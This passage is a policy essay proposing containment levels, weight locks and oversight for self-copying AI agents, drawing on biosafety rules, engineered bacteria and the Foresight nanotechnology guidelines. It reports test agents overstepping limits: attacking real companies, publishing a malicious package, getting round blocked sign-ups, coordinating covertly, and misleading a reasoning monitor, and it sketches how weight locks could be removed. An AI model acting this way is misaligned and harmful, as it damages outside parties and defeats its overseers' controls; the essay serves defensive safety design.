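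Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to pause whenever its safeguards are inadequate. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic still commits to delaying development in some situations, such as when it has a significant lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also publishes regular risk reports and sets nonbinding public safety goals.

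Anthropic stopped defining future safety levels because it found fixed lists of controls "overly rigid", according to an appendix to version 3.4 of its policy, in force since 8 July 2026. It now prefers to specify what a developer should have to argue about the risk and which attackers the argument should cover. ASL-2 and ASL-3 remain as names for protections the company already uses. The policy has four capability thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems and one for automated research. It has none for replication. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, lists a model's escape with its own weights as one of eight sabotage pathways.

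OpenAI made a similar choice. Its first safety framework, from 2023, tracked model autonomy, which included the ability to survive and replicate outside the company's control. In April 2025 OpenAI moved autonomous replication and adaptation to a list of "research categories", which it committed to studying but which have no thresholds that require safeguards. The list was for capabilities that did not yet meet all the criteria for tracking, which included a plausible and measurable route to severe harm.

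Anthropic's reasons for flexibility resemble the WHO's, and they are fairly persuasive for risks that nobody understands well. But a laboratory that follows the WHO's manual still has to meet the core requirements before it assesses anything, including details as small as how staff label samples. Anthropic has promised to keep its protections against weapons misuse at least as strong as they are now, which gives that threshold a minimum. Neither company has an equivalent minimum that takes effect when a model can copy itself.

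### When agents under test reached real systems

The four Anthropic incidents all happened in security exercises built by the same outside partner. In each exercise, a Claude model was given a fictional target to break into and told that it had no internet access. But the environments were misconfigured, and the models could reach the internet. In one incident, the model attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's. In another, it uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

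So far, this case is much like the one in Beijing. The testers had removed the models' usual safeguards against hacking, which is normal for such tests, and relied on isolation that nobody had adequately checked. The work was also divided between organisations, as it was at Pirbright. One built the environment and another ran its models there.

The models' behaviour has no parallel in a laboratory, because a virus blocked from one route out does not search for another. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept calling the internet simulated. After a closer look, it concluded that the models had tended to misread or disregard evidence that the systems were real, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. The model that uploaded the package first needed an email address. It tried and failed to pay for a phone number to register one,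 then found a free email provider that the library had not blocked.

In OpenAI's best-known incident, in July 2026, agents in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic found no coordination in its own incidents, where each run involved only one agent. In its published account, Anthropic does not describe any of its models copying itself to another machine.

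Software testers can keep a full record of a test, which is a clear advantage over biology, where investigators of an infection have to reconstruct what a worker did from memory and a few logs. Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts of its models' work. But its first search, which covered about 141,000, missed some relevant transcripts, and the company did not find the fourth incident, which dated from January, until August. That incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In February, unaware of it, Anthropic had published a risk report centred on Opus 4.6 that rated the risk of sabotage as "very low but not negligible". The incident was not sabotage in the report's sense, so the rating may still have been right, but a risk assessment is less reliable when the record of accidents behind it is incomplete.

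A low accident rate is not enough. The three incidents from the first search involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500 transcripts searched. Few laboratories could measure a failure rate that low, and fewer would worry about it. But at that rate, a developer that runs hundreds of thousands of tests will have several such failures, and even a single failure may be unacceptable if the agent can copy itself.

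### Containing an agent that looks for gaps

Safety engineers often use more than one barrier. If each of two barriers fails in one run out of 1,000, and the failures are independent, both will fail in one run in a million. That estimate is reasonable for a pair of laboratory doors, but far too optimistic for an AI agent that has got past one barrier and has hours left to study the other. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours.

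Biologists plan for intelligent opponents, but they expect those opponents to be people. WHO distinguishes biosafety, which prevents accidental exposure and release, from biosecurity, which prevents theft, misuse and unauthorised access. Biosafety calls for measures such as ventilation, and biosecurity for measures such as background checks. A self-copying AI agent requires both kinds of protection, because it is the dangerous material and might also try to copy itself out of the laboratory. Before the agent goes in, its containment should therefore have to withstand an attack by people at least as skilled as the agent.

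A drafter could combine this with the graded approach. The levels below depend on both the agent and the planned test, and each level includes the precautions of the one before it.

| Level | Agent and test | Added precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent fails several steps of replication even with good tools | Full logs, spending limit, no access to its own weights |
| 2 | The agent can do most steps separately | Outgoing connections blocked by default, with a check of the block before each series of runs |
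| 3 | The agent has copied itself in a test, or might do so in this one | Separate hardware, no real passwords, an attack on the network by human testers beforehand, automatic shutdown |
| 4 | The test is meant to make the agent better at copying itself | No physical connection to any other network, inspection of everything that leaves, erasure of the machines afterwards |

The company with 20 computers and 50 trials would need level 3 for the trials and level 4 for the extra training. Choosing a level for an untested agent is difficult because the tester needs to know its abilities first, and can only learn them by running it. The Asilomar participants faced a similar problem and advised starting with stronger protection, which scientists could adjust as their assessments of the risk changed. A developer could likewise run the first trials of any new model at level 3 and move later ones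 to a lower level if the results allowed it.

These levels would make tests less realistic. A network with no connections is a poor imitation of the internet, and an agent may behave differently once it notices the difference. Testers could build a larger simulation, but this brings back the confusion in Anthropic's incidents, where a model that expected a simulation treated real companies as part of it. The testers' instructions made the confusion worse because none specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. In the fourth incident, the model broke into other organisations' systems after it had been unable to abort its task. A rule could require a written list of permitted targets and a working way for the agent to stop, which would add little work.

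Automatic shutdown should respond to facts such as an outgoing connection, whatever the agent has written about it. A pressure alarm in a BSL-3 laboratory already works this way, because it responds to measured air pressure. When Anthropic tested its monitors on records of the incidents, those that could block actions as they happened reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards missed the package upload because it relied on the model's mistaken insistence that everything was simulated.

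A test environment for self-copying AI is easier to clean up than a biology laboratory. The laboratory has to prove that heat or chemicals have reached every surface, while a tester can erase or destroy the disks in 20 known computers. Data that has to leave the environment, such as logs and results, is the weak point. If another AI system reads the logs, instructions hidden in them could influence it, so a person or a simple filtering program should check them first.

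### Who sets the levels

Laboratory staff have a personal reason to respect biosafety levels, because they are usually the first to fall ill when containment fails. Employees of an AI company don't face that risk when an agent escapes, and strangers bear most of the damage. This makes it more important that someone outside the company sets the minimum containment level.

AI companies currently set their own containment levels. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of implementing the Responsible Scaling Policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. The company issued nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, while the WHO has published four editions of its laboratory biosafety manual since 1983. Frequent revision is sensible in a field that moves this fast,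 but it is awkward when a company revises a rule it has just found inconvenient. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late, and its new policy extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six (Anthropic, 2026). Its explanation that short deadlines led to rushed and poorer tests is plausible, but a laboratory that missed an inspection would not expect to change the inspection schedule itself.

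Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. On his account, people who thought the policy was binding had misread it. This is a fair defence of Anthropic's honesty, but it also means that such a policy cannot serve as a rule.

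Outside scrutiny has increased. The trust can approve the choice of external reviewers for risk reports, and those reviewers may publish their disagreements. About once a year, another outside party checks whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether the results were good. Anthropic argues that third parties should eventually decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate.

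Regulators in biology were not fully independent either. NIH wrote the guidelines for research it funded. At Pirbright, the British agriculture department licensed and inspected the site while also funding work there. After the outbreak, an official review recommended giving the inspections to the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. Still, no laboratory could change the containment level it was required to meet, and NIH had to publish any proposal to relax the requirements and take comments on it.

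A rule for AI could let a developer tighten its containment at any time without approval. To loosen it, the developer would have to show the regulator test results for the particular agent and wait for approval, and the regulator would publish the reasons for its decision. The rule would matter most for the minimum requirements, because company policies have already served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI. If lawmakers copy thresholds from those policies, they will also copy the decision to leave replication out.

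## Building limits into the organism: biological containment

At Asilomar, the geneticist Roy Curtiss suggested a way to limit the damage if a laboratory's doors and working practices failed to contain an organism. According to Time's *Making a Safer Microbe*, he volunteered to turn the E. coli strain that geneticists normally used into a mutant so weak that it would soon destroy itself outside the laboratory. Biologists call this approach biological containment. AI developers could try something similar by building a model that runs only where they intend it to.

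### Weak hosts and the 1-in-100-million standard

Researchers usually put foreign DNA into a bacterium by attaching the DNA to a vector. The vector may be a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that the cell copies along with its own) or a phage (a virus that infects bacteria). *Appendix I. Biological Containment* in the NIH guidelines considers the vector and its host cell together, as a host-vector system, because the DNA can escape either if the cell survives outside the laboratory or if it passes the vector to a hardier microbe.

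A Host-Vector 1 system provides moderate containment. The usual example is the K-12 strain of E. coli with a plasmid that cannot transfer itself to other cells. In a Host-Vector 2 system, fewer than 1 in 100 million cells may let the foreign DNA escape, either by surviving or by passing the DNA to another organism. Researchers measure this under laboratory conditions chosen to represent the natural environment.

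The NIH director had to certify that each system met the standard, after an advisory committee had examined data on how stable the weakening traits were, how well the cells survived and how often they passed on the DNA. NIH could also ask applicants to feed the bacteria to animals or human volunteers, since survival in a dish might not predict survival in a gut. Certification did not cover modified versions. After a minor change, showing that the weakening traits still worked could be enough, but a substantial change required complete testing.

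Curtiss's strain, chi-1776, became a Host-Vector 2 host. The review *Auxotrophy to Xeno-DNA* dates it to 1977 and describes it as the first E. coli strain that scientists made dependent on supplied nutrients for safety. It needs diaminopimelic acid (DAP), an ingredient of bacterial cell walls, and either thymine or thymidine, which it uses to make DNA. Alexander, Alexander and Curtiss were concerned that laboratories using the strain might be close to hospitals, so they tested it against human serum (*Bactericidal activity of human serum against Escherichia coli chi1776*, 1980). Serum from both healthy and ill people readily killed it.

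The designers also had to stop the strain from recovering its lost abilities. *Modified microorganisms and method of preparing and using same*, a patent that gives chi-1776 as an example, recommends deleting genes or disabling the same function with two separate mutations. A later mutation can reverse a change to a single letter of DNA, but it is very unlikely to restore a missing gene.

Since NIH relaxed its guidelines, most work with K-12 no longer needs such a weak host. The exemptions still generally require that the bacteria or their vectors cannot readily pass on DNA, according to a University of Utah fact sheet. Germany still reviews the strain's legal status. After it amended its genetic engineering safety rules in March 2021, its biosafety committee, the ZKBS (2021), had to reconfirm the biological safety measures it had recognised, including K-12 hosts.

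### How bacteria get around their limits

Biologists judge a built-in limit by its escape frequency, the fraction of cells that survive despite it. They spread a known number of cells on a medium that lacks whatever the cells depend on, count the colonies that grow, and divide that count by the number of cells they spread. The result depends heavily on the medium and on how long they wait before counting.

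Mandell, Lajoie and colleagues (2015), in *Biocontainment of genetically modified organisms by synthetic protein design*, made E. coli dependent on DAP by deleting one gene. On a medium without DAP, about 9 cells in a billion formed colonies within seven days, which is just inside the NIH limit. But DAP-dependent bacteria grew exponentially, without needing to mutate, in a broth containing the remains of dead E. coli, presumably because the dead cell walls supplied DAP. Similarly, Gallagher, Patel and colleagues (2015), in *Multilayered genetic safeguards limit growth of microorganisms to defined environments*, found that bacteria unable to make the vitamin biotin needed added biotin in a standard laboratory medium but not in media based on blood or soil.

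Mandell and colleagues therefore made their bacteria depend on a synthetic amino acid, bipA. Cells build proteins from amino acids by reading genes three letters at a time, and some of these three-letter codes mean "stop". The researchers started with a strain in which one stop code was free for another use and assigned it to bipA. They then redesigned essential enzymes to fold properly only with bipA at their core. Dead bacteria could not rescue this strain because they contain no bipA.

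A strain with two redesigned enzymes produced no colonies for three days, but a few appeared between the fourth and seventh days. The researchers sequenced three of these escapees and four from a strain with one redesigned enzyme. All seven had mutations that disrupted Lon, an enzyme that breaks down misfolded proteins. Without Lon, misfolded versions of the essential enzymes apparently lasted long enough to keep the cells alive. The researchers then altered the machinery that had sometimes inserted an ordinary amino acid in place of bipA. The improved strains produced no detectable escapees in 14 days.

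Bacteria can also acquire working genes from their neighbours. Mandell and colleagues tested this by mixing their strains with ordinary E. coli that could donate DNA. Escape was rarer in strains with more enzymes that depended on bipA, because a cell had to replace more of its genome to escape. After 50 minutes of contact, the cells that escaped from strains with several redesigned enzymes had the donor's DNA at all 23 places the researchers checked, and had lost engineered features.

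A kill switch instead produces a toxin when conditions are wrong. *'Deadman' and 'Passcode' Microbial Kill Switches for Bacterial Containment* (Chan, Lee and colleagues, 2015) describes two. The Deadman switch is named after the brake on old trains that stopped the train when the driver let go (MIT News, *"Kill switches" shut down engineered bacteria*). A supplied chemical keeps the switch in a safe state, and when the chemical is gone, the cell makes large amounts of toxin. The Passcode switch kills the cell unless it detects the right combination of chemicals.

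Any mutation that breaks a kill switch's toxin lets the cell live. A switch that leaks a little toxin also slows growth, so cells with a broken switch outgrow the others even before any escape. *Genetically stable CRISPR-based kill switches for engineered microbes* ranks kill switches among the hardest genetic circuits to maintain for this reason. Its researchers added redundant parts to their switches and selectively killed the bacteria in the guts of mice. One version also killed them after excretion. *A modular toolkit for theophylline-dependent synthetic auxotrophs via riboswitch-gated essential genes* criticises switches that leave the organism alive until somebody acts, a fault the Deadman switch avoids.

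Some kill switches are far too weak for the NIH standard. *An engineered bacterium auxotrophic for an unnatural amino acid* describes E. coli that carried a toxin and could make the antidote only with a synthetic amino acid. The estimated escape rate was 1.4 mutations per 100,000 cell divisions. The NIH standard is a fraction of surviving cells, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but at this rate a growing culture can quickly produce cells that escape.

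Gallagher and colleagues combined several kinds of limit. They put essential genes under artificial switches that stayed off unless the researchers supplied synthetic chemicals. They also gave the cells an enzyme that cuts their own DNA and a protective enzyme that depended on one of the same chemicals. The complete system had an escape frequency below 1.3 in a trillion.

| Limit | Escape frequency | Test without the required chemicals |
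|---|---|---|
| One switched essential gene (Gallagher and colleagues) | About 1 in a million | 24 hours |
| Dependence on DAP (Mandell and colleagues) | 8.97 in a billion | 7 days |
| Dependence on DAP and thymine (Mandell and colleagues) | 8.79 in a billion | 7 days |
| Several kinds of limit (Gallagher and colleagues) | Below 1.3 in a trillion | 24 hours |
| Dependence on bipA, improved strains (Mandell and colleagues) | None detected; limit of detection 2.2 in a trillion | 14 days |

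The 24-hour results might have been worse after a week, because escapees from Mandell's earlier strain took at least four days to appear. Results also may not carry over to another strain, since *Secure biosystems design in Saccharomyces cerevisiae establishes effective biocontainment strategies* found differences between laboratory and industrial yeasts.

### From escape frequency to survivors

Take a dense culture of 10 litres, the Asilomar limit for potentially harmful products. At a billion cells per millilitre, it contains 10 trillion cells. If the strain only just meets the NIH standard and the whole culture spills, the expected number of survivors is

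10,000,000,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 100,000.

Cells that escape containment are not necessarily fit enough to spread. Mandell and colleagues mixed escapees from their two-enzyme strain with a related strain that did not need bipA, starting with 100 escapees for every competitor. The competitor took over within eight hours. But escapees from a strain with a weaker dependence kept multiplying. A regulator therefore needs to know both how many escapees there are and how well they grow, because both affect the reproduction number, R.

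Suppose the designers add a second safeguard that, on its own, also lets through 1 cell in 100 million. How much it helps depends on how many of the cells that get past the first safeguard also get past the second. If the two are independent, 1 cell in 10 quadrillion gets past both, which means about one survivor for every thousand spills. If the same mutation defeats both safeguards, the second adds nothing and 100,000 cells still survive each spill. If one in a thousand of the cells that get past the first also gets past the second, about 100 survive.

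Gallagher and colleagues found that safeguards assumed to be independent can fail together. A single switched gene had an escape frequency of about 1 in a million, so two independent ones should have reached about 1 in a trillion, but the second gave no improvement. The researchers found recurring mutations in a gene for one of the proteins that kept the switches off, so one broken protein could presumably turn on both essential genes. In Mandell's test, adding dependence on thymine to dependence on DAP likewise made almost no difference, perhaps because the yeast extract in the medium already supplied enough thymine.

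Very low escape frequencies are also hard to verify. To see even one escapee at a rate of 1 in 10 quadrillion, researchers would on average have to test 10,000 litres of dense culture. In practice, they would have to multiply the escape rates of the separate safeguards and assume that the safeguards fail independently. Even when a test detects no escapees, some could survive a large release. At the detection limit for the improved bipA strains, a 10-litre spill could still leave about 22 survivors. The commentary *Biocontainment efficacy redefined* accepts that an escape rate of zero may be impossible to achieve or prove. It says that combined limits on growth can achieve a rate of 1 in 10 billion, though possibly by reducing the strain's fitness.

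### Three locks for model weights

A developer could make a model's weights depend on a remote key, much as chi-1776 depends on DAP. The developer would encrypt the weights, and the program that runs the model would have to request the key from the developer's server every time it started. A copy on a stranger's computer would not run if the server did not send the key.

However, an ordinary computer has to decrypt the weights before it can run them. Anyone with full control of the machine, including an agent with administrator rights, can then copy the decrypted weights from its memory. A stolen key can also decrypt any number of copies, whereas a stolen bottle of the nutrient bipA supports only a limited number of cells because bacteria use it up as they grow.

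Requiring approved hardware offers stronger protection. Some processors can keep data encrypted outside a protected area and prove to a remote server which software they are running. The server could release the key only to such a processor, so the machine's owner would never have access to the decrypted weights. This would restrict the agent's host range and exclude the cheap TV boxes in Anthropic's experiment. It would not stop the agent from copying itself between approved machines. Security researchers have also repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from protected processors, and the developer probably keeps an unlocked original, which a thief could take instead.

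An expiry date resembles a kill switch that acts after a set time. If the program only checks the computer's clock, someone can turn back the clock or delete the check. Expiry works better when the key server stops issuing keys after the date, but then it is only as strong as the key system. An expiry date could still be useful for forgotten copies, such as a model on an old test server, because nobody is trying to keep them running.

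Like weakened bacteria, locked models are less convenient to use. If the key server fails, every legitimate copy that needs a new key stops, possibly including one in a hospital. A developer could let copies run for a few days without contacting the server, but an escaped copy could also run for those few days. A rule would have to balance reliability against containment by allowing different periods for different uses.

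These locks work only if someone can withhold the key, so they are incompatible with open weights in the usual sense, which anyone may download and run on their own computer without permission. A developer could publish a locked file and give keys to approved users, but if one of them extracted the weights, that user could publish an unlocked version.

An AI with locked weights could also install a different model, which resembles the transfer of DNA to a hardier microbe. In Palisade's tests, Claude installed a Qwen model instead of itself, so a lock on Claude's weights would have made no difference. The NIH standard counts DNA transfer as an escape, and a standard for AI should count the installation of another model as one too.

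### Chance and intent

The mutations that let bacteria escape a safeguard arise at random, not through a search for its weakest part, and most mutations do not help the bacteria. Researchers who measure the escape frequency in enough cells can therefore reasonably estimate how many cells of the same strain will escape next time under the same conditions.

A software lock does not have a stable failure rate of this kind when an attacker can study it. Suppose that in a developer's tests, an agent tries a million times to start a locked model and fails every time. The agent may have tried only variations on a few bad ideas, in which case the tests are good evidence about its methods but poor evidence about the lock. If someone later finds and deletes the line of code that checks for the key, the lock will fail every time for anyone who repeats the change.

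AI agents can also learn from earlier failures. Anthropic's agents left notes for their successors, which a bacterium that dies on a plate cannot do. Trials of such agents are therefore not independent, and multiplying the failure rates of two locks would be even less reliable than it was for two switched genes. The locks may also fail together, since an agent that gains administrator rights may be able to remove several checks on the same computer.

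Breaking containment also does more damage in software. Many of the bacteria that escaped in these experiments grew slowly, and ordinary strains outcompeted them. A model works just as well after someone removes its lock. That person can then publish the unlocked model, so even a very difficult attack may need to succeed only once.

Software locks can be much stronger than biological ones if an attacker has to guess the key. The chance of guessing a 128-bit encryption key in one try is about 1 in 340 undecillion (a number with 39 digits), far lower than the biological figure of 1 in 100 million. But attackers usually steal the key or copy the AI's weights after the computer has decrypted them. The odds of guessing a key don't measure how reliable the people and programs that handle it are.

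Biological containment can also be removed deliberately. A skilled microbiologist could restore the genes that chi-1776 lacks or cut out a kill switch. MIT News reports Chan's suggestion that companies could use Passcode to stop competitors from using their bacteria, but a competitor able to edit the genome might remove the switch instead of guessing the code. The NIH standard was meant for accidents, and in most laboratory accidents nobody is trying to help the bacteria. With AI, the person holding the weights may want to remove a built-in limit, and the agent itself may try to remove it if its instructions give it a reason to.

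Software locks can still help. The small models that would fit on household devices still make many mistakes, and a lock that stops these models would reduce R even if an expert could break it. The benefit might be temporary, because the agents are improving and the lock stays the same unless the developer updates it.

### What a rule could require of a lock

A regulator could adopt much of the NIH certification procedure without its numerical threshold. The developer would describe the lock and submit evidence that it works, and an outside body would certify it. Like a risk rating, the certificate would lapse after a substantial change. It would also need to lapse when much more capable agents became available, even if the developer had changed nothing, because the lock would face stronger attackers.

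The evidence should come from people and AI agents who try to break the lock with full knowledge of how it works. Their report should state how long they tried, which tools they had and how far they got. Safes are already rated this way, by how many minutes they resist experts with specified tools. A software rating would become outdated sooner, because a published method could quickly unlock every copy of a model, whereas a burglar has to open each safe separately.

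Two locks should count as separate only if the developer can show that no single failure opens both. A key server and protected hardware are not independent if one administrator's password controls both the keys and the list of approved machines. Testers could check for independence by giving the attacker one lock's secrets and seeing whether the other lock still works.

The NIH guidelines let biological and physical containment partly substitute for each other. If the NIH director withdrew a host-vector system's certificate, researchers generally had to move the DNA to another system or work at a higher level of physical containment. An AI rule should allow less substitution. A certified lock might justify lighter duties for stored backups or ordinary helper agents, where the main worry is a misplaced copy. Such a lock should not lower the containment level for a test in which an agent is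 told to break out, because an agent that can get past the network's barriers may also be able to remove the lock.

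## Designing out uncontrolled replication: the Foresight guidelines

A lock restrains a replicator that could otherwise spread, but engineers can sometimes do the same work without such a replicator. The Foresight Institute recommended both approaches for molecular machines, and between 2000 and 2006 it increasingly emphasized the second. The choice between them has practical importance for someone drafting a rule on AI agents, because many companies already let one agent start others.

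### From grey goo to a set of rules

In a 1972 lecture quoted by Freitas and Merkle, the physicist Freeman Dyson predicted that people would learn to build self-reproducing machines, which could end poverty or quickly lead to ecological disaster. The engineer Eric Drexler brought the idea to a much wider audience with his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He described assemblers, tiny machines that would build things molecule by molecule, including more assemblers. He warned that artificial "plants" might crowd out real ones and that tough artificial "bacteria" might reduce the living world to dust within days. This became known as the grey goo problem. Drexler founded the Foresight Institute soon afterwards.

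Drexler was one of the 12 participants in the Monterey workshop of February 1999, which produced the first draft of the guidelines. The participants were still debating whether the draft was ready for wide publication when *Wired* printed an alarming article in April 2000 by Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) pointed out in *Why the future doesn't need us* that a bomb blows up only once, while one robot can become many. He now found some of Drexler's proposed safeguards naive. But he considered replication inside computer networks a nuisance that could at worst disable a machine or a network. Disabling a network is now more than a nuisance, because hospitals and power companies depend on theirs.

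Joy wanted scientists to give up research on self-replicating technologies. Kurzweil (2000) replied in *Promise and Peril* that these developments were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and oversight instead. The Foresight drafters also opposed a general ban, but they invited Joy to a discussion in May 2000, where he suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. Version 3.7 of the guidelines followed on 4 June and proposed cheaper insurance for developers who complied.

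Neil Jacobstein, who had worked on the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines* since Monterey, rewrote them in 2004 as three self-scoring sheets for professionals, companies and governments, and kept this format in version 6 of April 2006. Users score themselves from 0 to 5 on each item. In version 4, the sheet for professionals has eight items, so the maximum score is 40. A developer could score 35 and still get no points for designing manufacturing systems without self-replicating machines. Scoring encourages people to think about their work, but a rule should make an item like that a separate requirement.

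### How the safeguards were meant to work

Most of the design rules in version 3.7 of the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines* are ways to meet its ban on artificial replicators that could copy themselves in an uncontrolled environment.

One way to prevent uncontrolled replication is to make the machine depend on a fuel or ingredient that does not exist in nature, which the drafters called a "vitamin". The bacteria that depend on the synthetic amino acid bipA work on the same principle. If each new machine uses up some of the vitamin, the supplier also controls how many machines there can be. A kilogram would allow at most a million copies if each needed a milligram.

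In a broadcast design, a transmitter sends the machine instructions for building a copy one step at a time, so the machine doesn't store them. If the machine leaves the transmitter's range, it stops. Encrypting the broadcast makes it harder for anyone else to take control.

Freitas and Merkle describe a system that combines both methods. Tiny robotic arms on two surfaces build more arms, so their number doubles repeatedly until the surfaces are full. The arms need ready-made parts, power and control signals from outside, so they stop when someone cuts off the supply. The guidelines therefore allow exponential growth as long as somebody outside the system can stop it.

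Another rule is that a replicator carrying its own blueprint should store it in a code that magnifies copying errors. A single wrong character would then turn the whole decoded blueprint into nonsense, and the machine could not build anything from it. In an ordinary blueprint, a wrong instruction changes one part of the machine. The change is usually harmful, but occasionally it lets the machine get around a limit, and any copies inherit it.

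This protection could work while causing only a small share of copies to fail. If a blueprint has a million characters and the machine miscopies one character in a billion, about one copy in a thousand would contain an error and fail, while the rest would be identical to the original. The code is meant to make useless the kind of small mutations that let some bacteria escape their dependence on bipA. However, it offers no protection against a person who has the key, because they can decode the blueprint, change it and encode it again.

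Under the guidelines, designers should also route control signals through the whole device so that a piece of it cannot work alone, and program in a date on which it stops. Replication systems should keep records of what they have made, called audit trails. Products should be available to everyone unless they threaten global security, but the technology for making them should go only to responsible developers who have agreed to the guidelines.

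The drafters wanted designers to combine several safeguards. Freitas and Merkle listed 137 design properties of replicators, and Jacobstein regarded each as a possible point of control. He thought layers of controls could make a replicator as safe as anyone wanted. This is optimistic, because Gallagher and colleagues later found that two safeguards in a bacterium can fail together.

### Manufacturing without free-standing replicators

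Early proposals for nanotechnology relied on small self-replicating machines because useful products would require enormous numbers of them. In a 2004 paper that Freitas (2006) quotes in *Molecular Manufacturing*, Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that self-replicating machines were unnecessary. A factory could instead contain specialised molecular tools, each fixed in place and making one kind of part. Larger tools would join these parts into bigger ones until they had made a product of ordinary size. Jacobstein compared a tool removed from such a factory to a light bulb pulled from its socket.

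Phoenix and Treder (2003), in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, had already proposed a fairly large, self-contained factory under central control. They believed that people could use such factories widely and that the factories would pose no inherent danger. The factories' products could still be dangerous, and Phoenix and Drexler expected weapons to be a bigger problem than runaway replication.

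The case for factories depends on how much a free-standing replicator has to do. Freitas quotes a list of five abilities from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Phoenix and Treder ran. The replicator would have to:

- move through the environment;
- protect itself with a shell against chemicals and ultraviolet light;
- carry its blueprints and a computer to interpret them;
- break down whatever it found into simple materials;
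- build copies from those materials.

A factory tool needs only part of the last ability. Someone would have to develop the others at great expense and fit them all into one tiny device, and hardly anyone would buy the result.

The Center concluded that molecular manufacturing carried absolutely no risk of producing grey goo by accident. That is too certain a claim about machines that don't exist, but it is reasonable to think that five difficult abilities would rarely come together unless somebody was trying to combine them. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (Freitas, 2000) also considers an accidental origin highly unlikely. But it says such a replicator might result from deliberate attempts to create artificial life, perhaps with genetic algorithms, programs that improve designs by repeated variation and selection. That exception matters for AI because a model can gain abilities that its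 developer did not plan.

Phoenix and Drexler still wanted a ban on building anything that resembled a dangerous self-replicating machine. Freitas agreed, and wanted the rules for safer kinds of nanotechnology to depend on their risk. He compared this with the rules for explosives and fireworks, under which anyone may buy a road flare but only military specialists can legally obtain the most powerful plastic explosives. Such a ban is much easier to defend once engineers have shown another way to get the same benefits, because honest developers then lose little.

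Freitas opposed a ban on the whole field because he expected it to fail and to mainly hold back people working on defences. He quotes the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who notes that Britain banned private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875 and that German missiles later hit London. Much else happened in the 70 years between the two events, so the example proves little. The general point that bans restrain law-abiding people first is fair, but it also applies to Freitas's narrower ban.

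### Immune systems

A safe factory does not prevent a malicious engineer from building a replicator somewhere else. By 2006 Jacobstein accepted that a determined and sophisticated opponent could get around most guidelines and built-in controls. He therefore proposed an "immune system" of machines, deployed before any attack, that would find and deactivate hostile replicators. He acknowledged that attackers might turn these machines against one another, as in an autoimmune disease, and expected attackers and defenders to keep improving.

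One difficulty is that defenders might have little time to respond. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* considers solar-powered replicators that build themselves from the air, multiply about 2.7-fold every 46 minutes and eventually shut out the sun. Existing instruments would detect them when they blocked 1 per cent of sunlight, 1.85 days after the release of a single replicator. They would cover the sky about three and a half hours later. Better dust monitors might detect them when they were a million times rarer, but at the same growth rate this would add less than 11 hours of warning.

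Freitas suggested using non-replicating machines with nets to clear replicators from the air. He thought these machines could catch up because the replicators' growth would slow once they had blocked the sunlight. According to Lewis, Ray Kurzweil believed that any immune system would itself need self-replicating nanotechnology. Joy called such a shield "so outlandishly dangerous" that he could not imagine anyone trying to deploy it.

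Defenders seem to need self-replicating machines only if they can't prepare enough machines in advance. In software they usually can, because companies already send security updates from central servers to millions of devices. In 2003 somebody released Welchia, a worm that removed another worm, Blaster, and tried to install the missing Microsoft update, but its own traffic overloaded networks. A rule on self-copying agents should therefore make no automatic exception for ones built to repair computers.

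### Critics and evidence of use

Lewis quotes the lawyer Martine Rothblatt's complaint that nearly half the guidelines deal with self-replication, although the drafters seemed to think it unnecessary and unlikely. This criticism is a little unfair, since engineers also put a lot of effort into preventing nuclear meltdowns, which they hope will never happen. Rothblatt's more serious criticism is that the drafters wanted both minimal regulation and specific rules, which conflict because detailed rules tend to become long.

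The guidelines also do not provide for an institution to enforce them. They reserve the most dangerous technology for responsible developers, but nobody has the job of deciding who is responsible, and Jacobstein admitted that people would find it hard to agree. Rothblatt proposed a treaty body, modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat, with exclusive worldwide rights to produce replicators. A monopoly might work for machines that only a few laboratories could build, but it would be too late to impose one on AI models that anyone can download.

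Lewis's objection about timing has been right so far. Joy wrote that conversations with physicists had once convinced him nanotechnology might not work at all. He changed his mind in 1999 after hearing about progress in molecular electronics, and expected assemblers within about 20 years. Nobody has built one yet. Jacobstein, who was part of the project, asked in *Technical Considerations in the Foresight Guidelines for Nanotechnology Development* whether the drafters were justified in asserting that self-replicating assemblers were theoretically feasible.

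Lewis also thought that controls on replication distracted people from the more important question of how the intelligence controlling the machines would behave. In nanotechnology, engineers could at least separate the controlling computer from the replicating machines, for example by keeping them in different buildings. A self-copying AI agent both replicates and decides whether to replicate, so his objection is even stronger for AI. But controls on replication can still limit the damage when an agent behaves badly.

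Compliance was voluntary, and there is little evidence that anyone used the guidelines. The nanotechnology company Zyvex became their first corporate supporter in June 2000, but two of its scientists, Freitas and Merkle, had helped write them. Zyvex's president wanted funding agencies to require a pledge to follow the guidelines. In May 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that drew on the guidelines and called for a study of safe nanotechnology, including self-replicating machines and their release. The final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible.

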